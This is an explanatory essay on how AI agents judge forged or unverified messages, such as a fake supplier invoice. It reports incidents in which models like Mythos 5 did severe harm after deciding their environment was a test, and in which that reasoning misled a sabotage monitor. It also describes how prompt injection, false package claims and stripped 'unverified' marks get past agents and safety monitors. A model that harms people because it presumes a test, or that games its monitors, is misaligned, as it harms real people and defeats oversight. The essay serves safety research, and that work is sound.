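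The habit varies between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's replays of the Institute's incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from a particular point, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Training can also weaken the habit. Anthropic trained another version of Mythos 5 from a checkpoint partway through its training, with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. That version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

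A biased explanation can also mislead the next reader. Anthropic uses a language model to monitor transcripts for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in this incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had the same effect on the monitor as the "in force" line on the judges of RFCs. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general remedy. In the internal research model's run, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was doing.

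### Taking a real exchange for a test

A model can also mistake something real for a test. Developers run many artificial scenarios to see how their models behave, and models have become good at spotting them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the classifiers could distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This doesn't show that the difference in activations affects what the models do.

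Models told that they are in real use still assign some probability to being evaluated. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) put such a statement in models' instructions and asked them to estimate the probability that they were in an evaluation. The estimates ranged from 15% to 55%, and the wording of a prompt could affect them more than the statement did. With no instructions, the estimates were as high or higher, so the models didn't treat real use as the default.

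The models had some reason to discount the statement. A tester who wants a scenario to seem real would write the same words, and few businesses would tell their software that it isn't being tested. The statement could even be a sign of a test, just as an unrequested letter from Harrow's bank could be a sign of fraud.

Asking a model whether it is being evaluated can also change its judgement. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of how models respond to instructions to cover up crimes, tested four models with an added sentence that told them to state whether they were in an evaluation or in real use. Claude Sonnet 4 consistently and correctly concluded that it was in an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 did so in seven of ten attempts. But the study found signs in the transcripts that the models had taken the added sentence itself as a clue, so their answers can't show what they would have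 assumed without being asked.

An unusual request can also suggest a test, which misleads the model when the request is real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the dangers worth testing for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. How strongly it should suspect one depends on the base rate of tests. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 is a test, and a certain kind of dramatic request is 50 times as common in tests as in real use. An exchange with such a request still has only about a 5% chance of being a test. A model that has seen thousands of artificial crises in training and hardly any real ones could easily estimate a far higher chance.

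Tests that imitate ordinary use arouse less suspicion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured signs of suspicion in GPT-5.2 in three ways. The rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional tests were. This helps developers who want realistic tests, but it also gives a model less chance of telling simulated use from real use, even when it reasons well.

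### What the belief does to behaviour

Researchers first worried that models would behave well only when they thought somebody was testing them. In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", or harmful conduct by models acting as agents. In some of its staged scenarios, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up this work in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. *I must delete the evidence* cites the 2025 study as evidence that models sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated and follow human values only then.

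The 2026 incidents showed the opposite pattern. Anthropic ran a simulated version of the misconfigured test 150 times with Mythos 5, which did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In 76% of those harmful runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the computers were real but took the people it met for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both were real. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in about a third of runs, also only after stating that the environment was fake. The models were right this time, because the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to real situations.

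These runs show only that the stated belief and the harmful conduct occurred together. A model might call its surroundings fake because it was already going to act. Anthropic's experiment with the internal research model is better evidence of cause, because it changed the model's reasoning directly. Replayed from the point where it had originally recognised a real company and stopped, the model stopped again only 5.5% of the time. The model stopped every time when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, 14% of the time after a neutral opening, and never after a statement that the internet was simulated.

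The two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to. An agent that believes it is being tested believes that somebody is watching, and often also that nobody can get hurt. In a blackmail scenario, believing that it is being watched encourages the agent to behave well. In a hacking exercise, where the examiner has asked for an attack, believing that the victims are imaginary removes the agent's main reason to hold back.

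Knowing how often a model suspects a test is therefore not enough without knowing how the suspicion changes its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the published assessment gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A payments agent that took the Harrow invoice for a test might check it with unusual care because it expected an examiner, or pay it because it thought no money would move.

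## Messages that claim authority and proofs of origin

Suppose the Harrow invoice arrives with an email in the finance director's name: "Pay this today. I've already spoken to Harrow, so there's no need to phone them." The email has authority only if the director wrote it, and the agent can't tell that from the wording. AI companies have written rules for messages like this, and the rules mostly work by making it matter less whether the message is genuine.

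### Orders inside documents

Anthropic separates messages from Claude's principals from everything else Claude reads, such as emails, web pages and tool results. Claude should treat instructions in this other material as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but should consider that the email contains them when it decides what its principals would want. The same applies to reports from other copies of Claude working under its direction. An agent that finds the director's email in an inbox should therefore not take orders from it, even if the director wrote it, unless the furniture maker's own instructions give such emails that authority.

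Anthropic is just as strict about messages that claim to come from the company itself. Claude should assume by default that it isn't talking with Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that it is, because people may imitate Anthropic to manipulate Claude.

Requests to stop are an exception. If a request to pause really comes from Anthropic, Anthropic wants Claude to comply and voice any disagreement. Claude often can't tell whether the request is genuine, but a related rule makes this less of a problem. Claude should normally trust text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator or Anthropic only as much as it trusts the user, but it can be less wary if the text asks for more caution. For example, if the operator has allowed cursing and a purported operator note in the user's message forbids it, Claude can follow the note, because it would also stop cursing if the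 user asked.

This works because obeying a forged request to be careful usually does little harm, though a rival could still delay the furniture maker's business with repeated forged requests to pause. A request can also sound cautious without being so. For example, fraudsters often tell people that their bank account has been hacked and that they must move their money to a "safe" one. The agent has to judge such a request by what would happen if it were carried out.

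OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which ranks the sources of instructions in a chain of command. The current version appeared in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked the platform first, then the developer, the user and tools. It required models to assume by default that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "contain untrusted data", and to treat any instructions in them as information. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged in the new version, which now lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk.

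The two companies would thus handle the director's email in much the same way, but they differ on messages from the AI's developer. In OpenAI's scheme, the highest level of instructions comes only from the Model Spec. A message in the conversation can't have that authority even if OpenAI really wrote it, so an impostor can't gain it by forging one. Anthropic counts itself among Claude's principals and could in theory send a message during a conversation, so Claude may have to judge whether a message really came from Anthropic.

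The new Model Spec also has an example close to the Harrow case. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it, ChatGPT has permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details.

Models have become good at ignoring orders in documents, partly because developers train them to. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* describes a training method that uses simple conflicts between instructions, so that a short program can check whether the model obeyed the right one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers planted instructions in what a model was reading. They succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down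 from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

### False statements that contain no orders

An agent that follows these rules won't take orders from the email, whoever wrote it, which limits the harm a forgery can do. But the email also claims that the director has already spoken to Harrow. The rules don't cover whether to believe that claim, and an agent that believes it might decide on its own to skip the phone call.

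Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested how much an attacker can achieve with a false statement alone. A programming agent had to choose between two packages in a public catalogue and add one to a project. In one example, the package connreef had 4.2 million downloads a week, while its competitor poolwarden had 61,000 and had gone 14 months longer without an update. The agent installed poolwarden after its publisher added a sentence to the package's description falsely claiming that connreef was frozen and that poolwarden was its maintained successor.

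Sentences like this one worked in all 72 pairs of packages. Across thirteen other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions overall, ranging from none with some models to almost all with others. Louck and colleagues also presented every description as a statement by its publisher. The attack still worked in all 72 pairs, because the agent relied on the claim even while naming the publisher as its source.

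Their remedy is to check whether the speaker has standing, meaning the right to make claims about that subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but has no standing to declare a competitor's package frozen. A program can check this from the catalogue's ownership records, without finding out whether that package really is frozen. When the team used the check to decide which entries to edit, it stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. It can't catch a publisher's false claims about its own package.

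For the same reason, it wouldn't expose the forged Harrow invoice. A supplier has the right to announce its own new bank account, and the furniture maker has no catalogue that shows who wrote the announcement.

### Why an honest developer looks like an impostor

Suspicion also makes things harder for people who are telling the truth. An AI company that worries its model has unintended goals might offer to let the model direct some money to a cause of its choice in return for evidence about those goals. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes deals of roughly this kind and describes credible commitment as a fundamental challenge for them.

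In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden explains that a model could reasonably distrust any offer it receives, because people control much of what it remembers and perceives, and researchers routinely test models in made-up scenarios. A sincere developer's message would read much the same as one from a researcher running an experiment or a stranger using the company's name.

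Suppose that a model receives 1,000 offers in its developer's name, of which 10 are sincere, 590 are experiments and 400 come from outsiders. Any given offer then has only a 1% chance of being sincere.

The first of Finnveden's three proposals is that companies shouldn't deceive models about deals, either by making false offers or by staging experiments that closely resemble real offers. This would remove the 590 experiments, but the sincere offers would still make up only 10 of the remaining 410, or 2.4%. It would help much more if the model could tell that it was running inside the company, because it could then rule out the outsiders too.

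The second proposal is an "honesty string", a fixed sequence of characters that the company promises never to use alongside a lie. The company would train its models to recognise the string and would filter it out of anything outsiders type. Suppose all 10 sincere offers carry the string, none of the experiments do, and 1% of the outsiders, or 4, get it past the filter. Then 10 of the 14 offers with the string are sincere, so a model that sees it has a 71% chance of reading a sincere offer.

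Under the third proposal, the company would compensate models that suffer harm by helping it, especially if it had deceived them. This reduces what a model loses by believing an insincere offer, though it doesn't make offers more likely to be sincere. The company would have to save the models and the records of what happened. Finnveden hopes far more capable AI systems could later use these to work out what the company owes.

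### Objections to the honesty proposals

A model learns about a company's honesty policy from training data that the company chose, so the policy itself could be a lie. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a research note that turns Finnveden's ideas into a sample policy, acknowledges this problem and suggests building a long public record, because advanced models may be able to tell real internet discussions from synthetic ones, or may think it unlikely that a company would bother to fake them. The company would also promise not to remove reports of its own violations from the training data. These measures would make a fake policy harder to maintain, but a model still couldn't rule one out.

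Forethought puts a pair of "honesty tags" around a statement instead of using a single string, and hasn't decided whether to publish the tags. Publishing them would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but would also show impostors exactly what text they need to get past the filter. Forethought also wants models to be trained to distinguish the real tags from close imitations. The filter can't protect a model that people can run outside the company's control, and the draft policy requires the company to teach such models how weak the protection is.

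Ruling out certain kinds of false scenarios also limits safety research, because the company can't study them. The draft policy therefore allows false statements inside the tags when a model must withstand any possible input, but only if that model has been trained not to trust the tags.

In the discussion of *Being honest with AIs* on the forum LessWrong, one objection was that nobody lends a million dollars on good faith, and that high enough stakes need a contract "with real bite". A public promise has some force, because a company that breaks it loses its reputation. Another objection was that compensation would have to be capped, because a company couldn't repay an AI that had given up, say, an 80% chance of taking over the world. Some people would therefore give AIs a place in the legal system so that they could enforce a contract.

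Anthropic's constitution contains a hope for "trusted communication in both directions" between the company and Claude, but no method for it.

### Secret words

If Harrow and the furniture maker agree on the word "kestrel" by phone, Harrow can include it in any letter that changes its bank details. An agent can check for the word by reading the letter, as long as the word is in its context. The word is much stronger evidence than a correct letterhead. If one forger in 1,000 knows the word and Harrow always includes it, finding it has a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

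Once Harrow uses the word "kestrel" in a letter, anyone who sees that letter, including a thief with access to Harrow's mailbox, can put the word in another one. Reusing a genuine proof in this way is called a replay. Using each word only once prevents replays, but the agent then needs a record of the words Harrow has already used. A fraudster might also get the word from the agent by posing as a confused new bookkeeper and asking what to put in the letter.

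The word also isn't tied to the rest of the text, so if somebody intercepts the letter and changes the account number, the letter still contains "kestrel".

### Digital signatures

A digital signature solves that last problem because it depends on the whole message. The sender first turns the message into a number *m*, using a public procedure called a hash function. In RSA, a widely used system, the sender then calculates the signature *s* from *m* and a private key *d*:

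*s* = *m*^*d* mod *n*

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The reader uses the public key, which consists of *n* and another number *e*, to check that

*s*^*e* mod *n* = *m*

With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a message whose number *m* is 4 has the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The reader works out 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This equals *m*, so the signature is valid. If somebody changes the account number, *m* changes and the check fails.

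An agent could do this calculation without tools, but anybody could work out the private key by factoring 33. In practice, *n* typically has about 617 digits. With the usual choice of *e*, the check takes 17 multiplications of numbers that long, or more than six million single-digit multiplications, not counting the divisions and the hash. A model could in principle write out every step, but one mistake would make the result wrong. Finnveden knows of no scheme that would let a language model verify a private key in a single forward pass, meaning one run through its layers with no tools.

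A program can check a cryptographic proof of origin in about a millisecond, but the agent then has to trust the program's report, which it also receives as text. Finnveden guesses that keeping an AI's tools safe from tampering is about as easy as filtering an honesty string, so cryptography may not help much here.

Signatures don't expire by themselves, so somebody could send Harrow's signed invoice twice and get it paid twice, unless the signed text includes a unique number and the receiver keeps a list of the numbers it has seen. If a thief steals Harrow's private key, the thief's signatures will pass the same check as Harrow's. The agent also needs to get Harrow's public key from somewhere other than the letter, because a forger can generate a new pair of keys, sign with one and enclose the other.

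### Content that proves itself

Some messages contain proof of their origin. Suppose an AI company multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers, publishes the product *N* and keeps the two factors secret. Years later, it can include the factors in a message to show that the message comes from whoever published *N*. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no publicly known method can factor a number of that size on existing computers.

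An agent without tools can check the factors much more easily than it can check a signature, because it can compare remainders. It picks a four-digit prime at random and divides each factor and *N* by it. If the factors are right, the product of their two remainders must leave the same remainder as *N* when divided by the prime.

If the factors are wrong, their product differs from *N* by a number of at most 600 digits. Fewer than 200 primes above 1,000 can divide such a number, and there are 1,061 four-digit primes. A check with a random four-digit prime therefore misses the error less than 19% of the time, and five independent checks all miss it less than once in 4,000 times. The five checks take about 6,000 short steps of long division, which is tedious but feasible. The agent must also require that both factors have 300 digits, since anybody could offer 1 and *N*.

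Correct factors show that somebody who knew them has released them. Anyone can then copy them into another message, and like "kestrel", they aren't tied to the rest of the text. The agent also has to know *N* from a source it trusts, such as its training data, and recall all 600 digits correctly. If the message supplies *N*, a forger could have chosen the factors and multiplied them to get it.

Checking a mathematical proof requires no secret. An agent can check a short proof by reading it, but a long one needs a program that verifies formal proofs. If every step is valid, the theorem is true even if the letter containing it is forged. Anyone can copy a valid proof, so it reveals little about who sent the letter, but it can be evidence of when the letter was written. If the letter correctly solves a problem that nobody had solved by the model's training cutoff, that supports its claim to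 have been written after the cutoff.

Most documents contain nothing of this kind. Harrow can't write a calculation that shows it has changed banks.

### A signed message can still be false

Louck and colleagues repeated their experiment with a valid signature attached, and the false claim still worked in 69 of 72 pairs. In half of its replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature showed only that the publisher vouched for the package, which nobody had disputed.

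Ghosh designed the Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) protocol because a signature proves which agent sent a message but doesn't prove that its claims are true. For example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81. It claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the shop's server. If a web page has manipulated the first agent, or if that agent has mistaken a failed tool call for a success, it will sign false claims as readily as true ones.

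In PCM, the agents never hold a signing key. A separate service, the signer, records each agent's tool calls, and who reported each result, in a log that the agents can't write to. A record that the refund tests passed can count as proof if an independent program ran them and reported the result to the signer, but if the agent ran and reported them itself, the record contains only the agent's own claim.

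The sending agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the signer signs the whole message and adds the time and a unique number. Each record comes with a chain of hashes that shows it belongs to the log. The chain's length grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so each record in a log of a million needs only 20 hashes. The receiver's software then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. The refund request also carries Alice's approval, which covers only this order, up to $200, for one hour. The agent can't pass this approval on to others.

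The records have to show what Alice approved. An agent names its own tool calls, so it could label a call that only read a file "refund-81-approved". PCM therefore ignores the name and compares the approval with the recorded action.

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. It accepted 10 of the lies, rejected 626 and let through 76 with a warning that the claim was unproven. Ghosh's models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and all 712 of the lies. The comparison is a little unfair, because those protocols mostly establish who sent a message or who authorised a payment, and Ghosh chose the kinds of lies. But it shows that proof of identity catches few false reports of what happened.

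All 10 lies that PCM accepted relied on outdated records. For instance, the tests passed, then failed after somebody changed the code, but the sender cited the earlier pass. A record can prove that a claim was once true, but not that it still is. The sender also chooses which records to show, so a missing record proves nothing. The guarantees no longer hold if someone takes over the signer or steals the log's key.

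PCM also covers only what passes through the signer, and Harrow's bookkeeper doesn't use the furniture maker's signer. So the log could prove that an agent fetched the letter about the new account from the inbox, but not that Harrow wrote it.

### How "unverified" disappears between agents

A warning that a claim is unproven is useful only if it reaches whoever makes the decision. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, September 2026) measured what happens when it doesn't. Hu had eleven models act as safety monitors, which approve or refuse other agents' actions. The 40 risky actions in the test, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data, would have been fine with proper authorisation.

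Each request came with a note that the action was authorised. In one version, the note began with "(UNVERIFIED)" and attributed the claim to the agent that had planned the action. In another, it stated only that the action was authorised. Here is how often five of the monitors approved the risky actions:

| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Marked unverified | No mark | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
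| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |

Removing the mark raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Some increase is reasonable, because an unmarked claim might have been checked, but the monitors approved these claims almost as often as ones marked verified. Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly everything that claimed authorisation, with or without the mark.

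Ordinary processing often removes the warning mark, even without an attacker. Hu had five models summarise notes that carried it, and they lost the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of their outputs. Models that shortened notes for storage in an agent's memory lost it in 36% to 90%. One such note became an instruction to reset the chief executive's password and send out the new one, "as per authorization".

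Hu then connected a summariser, a memory and a monitor. With the warning intact, the three monitors tested approved at most 5% of the risky actions. Once the notes had passed through the summariser and the memory and lost the warning, the monitors approved between 57% and 81%. The warning made them more cautious about everything, though, without making them good judges. With it, they also refused between 47% and 100% of a set of harmless actions, and without it they refused none of these.

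A better summariser helped little. It kept some wording about verification in 98% of cases, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summariser tended to write that the action was authorised and add at the end that verification wasn't available, so the caveat no longer clearly applied to the claim. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the actions with the label "unverified" and 87% when the label was changed to "requester-reported". As with the package descriptions, naming the source of a claim didn't make the model treat it as unverified.

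Hu also told the monitors to accept an authorisation only if somebody had explicitly verified it. This removed the effect in two Qwen models but increased it in a third, and Llama began to refuse many harmless actions even when their authorisation was marked verified. The monitors were small or fairly old models. The strongest current ones may preserve and interpret caveats better, but a monitor still can't consider a warning that an earlier summary has deleted.

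Hu recommends attaching a claim's status to it as separate data that the monitor reads directly, but didn't build such a system. The furniture maker could do this by adding a field to its payment software that says "bank details not confirmed". Only the accounts clerk could change the field, and the software would block payment until she did, no matter how many agents had summarised Harrow's letter.

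## When to trust without proof

Most letters that reach the furniture maker's agent have no secret word, signature or log to back them up, but the agent still has to decide what to do with each one. People face the same problem whenever they rely on what somebody tells them. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any serious statement meant to inform, not just evidence in court, and they have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether a listener needs a reason to believe it.

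### The argument for trusting by default

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, sets out the main argument for default trust before attacking it:

1. People often gain knowledge from what others tell them.
2. A listener generally can't confirm independently that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge this way only if they have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy.
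4. So they have that right.

The right lapses if the listener has strong evidence against the speaker, but the listener doesn't have to look for any.

David Hume would have rejected the second step. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that we trust reports because experience has taught us that they usually match the facts. He remarked that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than relying on testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*), but he considered it ordinary reasoning from past observations, like expecting rain from dark clouds.

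C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992) argues against Hume that nearly everyone has personally checked only a tiny share of the reports they believe. If Hume meant the experience of humanity as a whole, each of us knows about that experience only from other people's reports, so using it to justify trust in reports is circular.

In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Thomas Reid argued that nature gives people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they are told. If trust came from experience, small children would be the hardest people to convince, but they are the easiest. This is good evidence about where trust comes from, but it doesn't show that children's trust is justified, because they also believe false things they are told, such as that the tooth fairy exists.

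Coady tried to justify trusting reports without proof. He argued that if a community's reports bore no relation to the facts, nobody could learn what its words meant, so wherever people share a language, many of their reports must be true. But this argument is about reports in general, and most letters announcing a new bank account could still be forgeries.

Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) defends an "Acceptance Principle". As Graham states it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2018), a person is entitled to accept anything that is presented as true and that they understand, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge argues that this entitlement needs no support from experience, because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and reason aims at truth. Graham raises three doubts about the argument. A forged invoice for £18,400 illustrates one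 difficulty, since it can be rational to lie for that much money. Even under the principle, a request to pay into a new account is arguably a stronger reason not to accept the invoice.

Fricker answers that the second step confuses two tasks. She agrees that nobody can confirm that testimony as a whole is reliable, because children learn their language and their picture of the world by trusting what they hear. But a listener only needs evidence that the speaker is sincere in making this particular statement and competent on its subject. Listeners may start by assuming sincerity, and also competence on matters people seldom get wrong, such as what they had for breakfast. But they must stay alert for signs to the contrary, or they are gullible.

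In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey takes the middle position that the speaker's statement has to be reliable and the listener needs some positive reason to accept it, though that reason needn't be sufficient by itself. In her best-known example, a man in a forest finds a book that an alien has dropped. It seems to be a diary in English, and in it he reads that tigers have eaten some of the alien's companions. He has no evidence against this, but he also has no idea whether these aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction or use English words the way we do. Lackey concludes that believing the report would be irrational, even if it is true and the alien is reliable. In *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2019), Christopoulos objects that hybrid views like Lackey's still have the problems they were meant to solve.

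The agent is better placed than the man in the forest, because it has learned a great deal about invoices and the people who send them. But philosophers in this debate usually start from the fact that a certain speaker said something, and ask whether to believe it. The agent doesn't know who the speaker is, so it first has to treat "Harrow Fittings wrote this" as a claim by an unknown author. If a thief typed the letter, Harrow said nothing, and Harrow's honesty is irrelevant. Fricker bases her presumption of sincerity on the fact that nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere, and she warns against inferring that a thing has some property when a significant share of similar things lack it. If one in ten invoices with new bank details is forged, as in the earlier example, her presumption doesn't cover them.

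### A reader that learned from text

Nearly everything a language model knows comes from sentences somebody wrote, whereas a person has checked at least some reports firsthand. Coady's objection to Hume therefore applies to the model with more force. Reynolds (2026) discusses exceptions in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. In some training, a program runs the model's code or checks its proofs, which corrects the model against something other than people's opinions. But this correction only covers what the program can check, and it stops when training ends.

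A model therefore can't establish independently that testimony is generally reliable. If Fricker is right, people can't either, and don't need to. She asks only for evidence about a speaker that doesn't depend on that speaker's own word, and testimony from others can provide this. If the agent learned the VAT rate from a tax authority's website, it can use it to check Harrow's sums.

The agent still has nothing to check Harrow's account number against. One of Guan's tests gave models the sort of evidence Hume had in mind, a log of how often each of two informants had been right over twenty weeks, but a single letter comes with no such log.

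The model also has more trouble than a human reader in tracing what it remembers to a source. People often remember who told them something, and can stop believing it if that person turns out to be a liar. Reynolds predicts that training preserves the general patterns of what people write better than it preserves sources, exact quotations or later corrections. A model may then be unable to tell whether two things it remembers came from the same place, so two memories from one source can seem to corroborate each other.

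Reynolds also denies that a model is a normal hearer, because it has inherited what people have told each other but doesn't take part in the exchange as someone who trusts others under shared norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that defenders of default trust think our vast knowledge from testimony depends on belonging to a community of knowers. If a model doesn't belong to that community, it doesn't automatically share our entitlement to trust, and the practical question is how often trusting would mislead it.

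Fricker's alternative, monitoring the speaker, also works less well on text. She thinks that few people are expert liars and that a liar's manner and tone of voice often give them away, but a letter has no tone of voice. Michaelian (2010) argues from the psychology of lie detection that even face to face, people who monitor speakers do only about as well as people who trust them blindly.

### Whether models lean towards believing

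Psychologists measure truth bias as the share of statements that a judge calls truthful, whether or not they are. If half the statements are lies, an unbiased judge calls about 50% of the statements truthful.

Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and used three prompts to ask which were honest. A fake review is closer to a forgery than most lies are, because it is passed off as a guest's. In the main comparison, models that reason before answering called 59% of the reviews truthful, and models that don't called 71% truthful. But the models varied so much that these averages are a poor guide. GPT-4.1 called 91% truthful and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45%. With DeepSeek's models, the difference was reversed. The reasoning model R1 called 79% truthful and the non-reasoning model V3 55%.

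Prompts can also change the direction of the bias. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that models leaned towards "truthful" when given a simple question. Telling them to reason step by step pushed the smaller models towards "deceptive", but mostly not the larger ones.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 39,200 judgments of 700 statements, including court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each judgment came from one of four models, told to apply one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the model also received passages from that theory's main texts. Overall, the models were right 54.6% of the time, and the passages made no difference to their accuracy.

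The choice of theory hardly affected accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but it greatly affected bias. Models using truth-default theory, which holds that people mostly tell the truth and mostly believe each other, called 88% of the statements truthful. Those using the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details somebody could check, called only 32% truthful. Levine created truth-default theory, but he didn't build the theory-guided systems or analyse the results. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they had no useful evidence, but didn't give them better evidence.

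Models also believe unnamed speakers almost as readily as established facts. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and asked how likely a statement about it was. Wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. Jhang presented extra information, like the festival, either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said". When presented as an established fact, it moved the probabilities by 16 to 29 points on average, depending on the setup (the model and how Jhang ran it). Attributing it to "someone" reduced the shift by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 setups, and by less or not at all in the other two. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, the shift was about 19 points and the reduction only 2 to 4.

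Jhang doesn't say whether this is too trusting, because nobody knows how large the shifts should have been. People rarely lie about festivals, so a small discount may be about right for a claim about a festival but far too small for one about a new bank account. Whether a model can adjust the discount to the speaker matters more, and the evidence is discouraging. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate a news site's reliability before answering, the ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with an established measure. But a site's measured reliability correlated at only 0.09 with how far the models then changed their answers.

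### How sure is sure enough

If a prompt can largely determine how readily a model believes a document, someone has to decide how readily it should. The right level depends on what the agent will do with the document, because an agent can be right not to act on a letter it thinks is probably genuine.

Let *p* be the probability that the document is genuine. Let *G* be the gain from acting on a genuine document and *L* the loss from acting on a forgery, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average if

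*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > 0

which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Suppose the furniture maker receives an invoice for €10,000, and paying it today avoids a late fee of €200. If the invoice is forged, paying it loses the €10,000. The agent should therefore pay only if *p*, the probability that the invoice is genuine, is above 10,000 ÷ 10,200, or about 98%.

To pay, the agent needs odds of more than *L* to *G*, which here is 50 to 1. In the earlier example, the odds that an invoice with new bank details was genuine started at 9 to 1. A correct letterhead raised them to 44 to 1 if all forgers were crude, which still isn't enough. If half the forgers copy a real invoice faithfully, no text can more than double the odds, so they reach 18 to 1 at most. In that case the agent shouldn't pay based on the text alone.

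Other actions have very different thresholds (the amounts are invented):

| Action | Loss if forged | Gain if genuine | Act only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice to avoid a late fee | €10,000 | €200 | 98% |
| Pay it to avoid losing a delivery | €10,000 | €5,000 | 67% |
| Send a year's payments to the new account to avoid the fee | €120,000 | €200 | 99.8% |
| Hold a payment for a day because a letter warns of fraud | €20 | €10,000 | 0.2% |

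No single threshold of certainty suits every decision. An agent that needs 98% certainty before it does anything would ignore a fraud warning that is probably genuine. If it instead acted on anything above 50%, it would pay invoices that each have a 90% chance of being genuine. Over 1,000 such invoices, it would save €180,000 in late fees and lose €1 million to thieves.

The delivery example shows why fraudsters make threats. "Pay today or we stop deliveries" increases what the furniture maker gains by paying if the letter is genuine, so the probability of genuineness needed to justify paying falls from 98% to 67%. But if fraudsters make this threat five times as often as real suppliers do, it is also evidence that the letter is fake. The odds that the letter is genuine fall from 9:1 to 1.8:1, or 64%, so the agent still shouldn't pay.

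The formula depends on accurate estimates of the loss and the probability. If the bank can usually recover half of a stolen payment, the loss is €5,000 and the threshold drops from 98% to 96%. The probability is harder to estimate. Jhang cites earlier research that found models mostly state confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. An answer of "95%" or "100%" doesn't reliably show whether the probability that an invoice is genuine is above or below 98%. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, extreme answers became less common in all 15 setups, but without true probabilities for comparison, the experiment couldn't show whether the milder answers were more accurate.

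Even above the threshold, the agent still has to ask whether the invoice is accurate and whether it has permission to pay.

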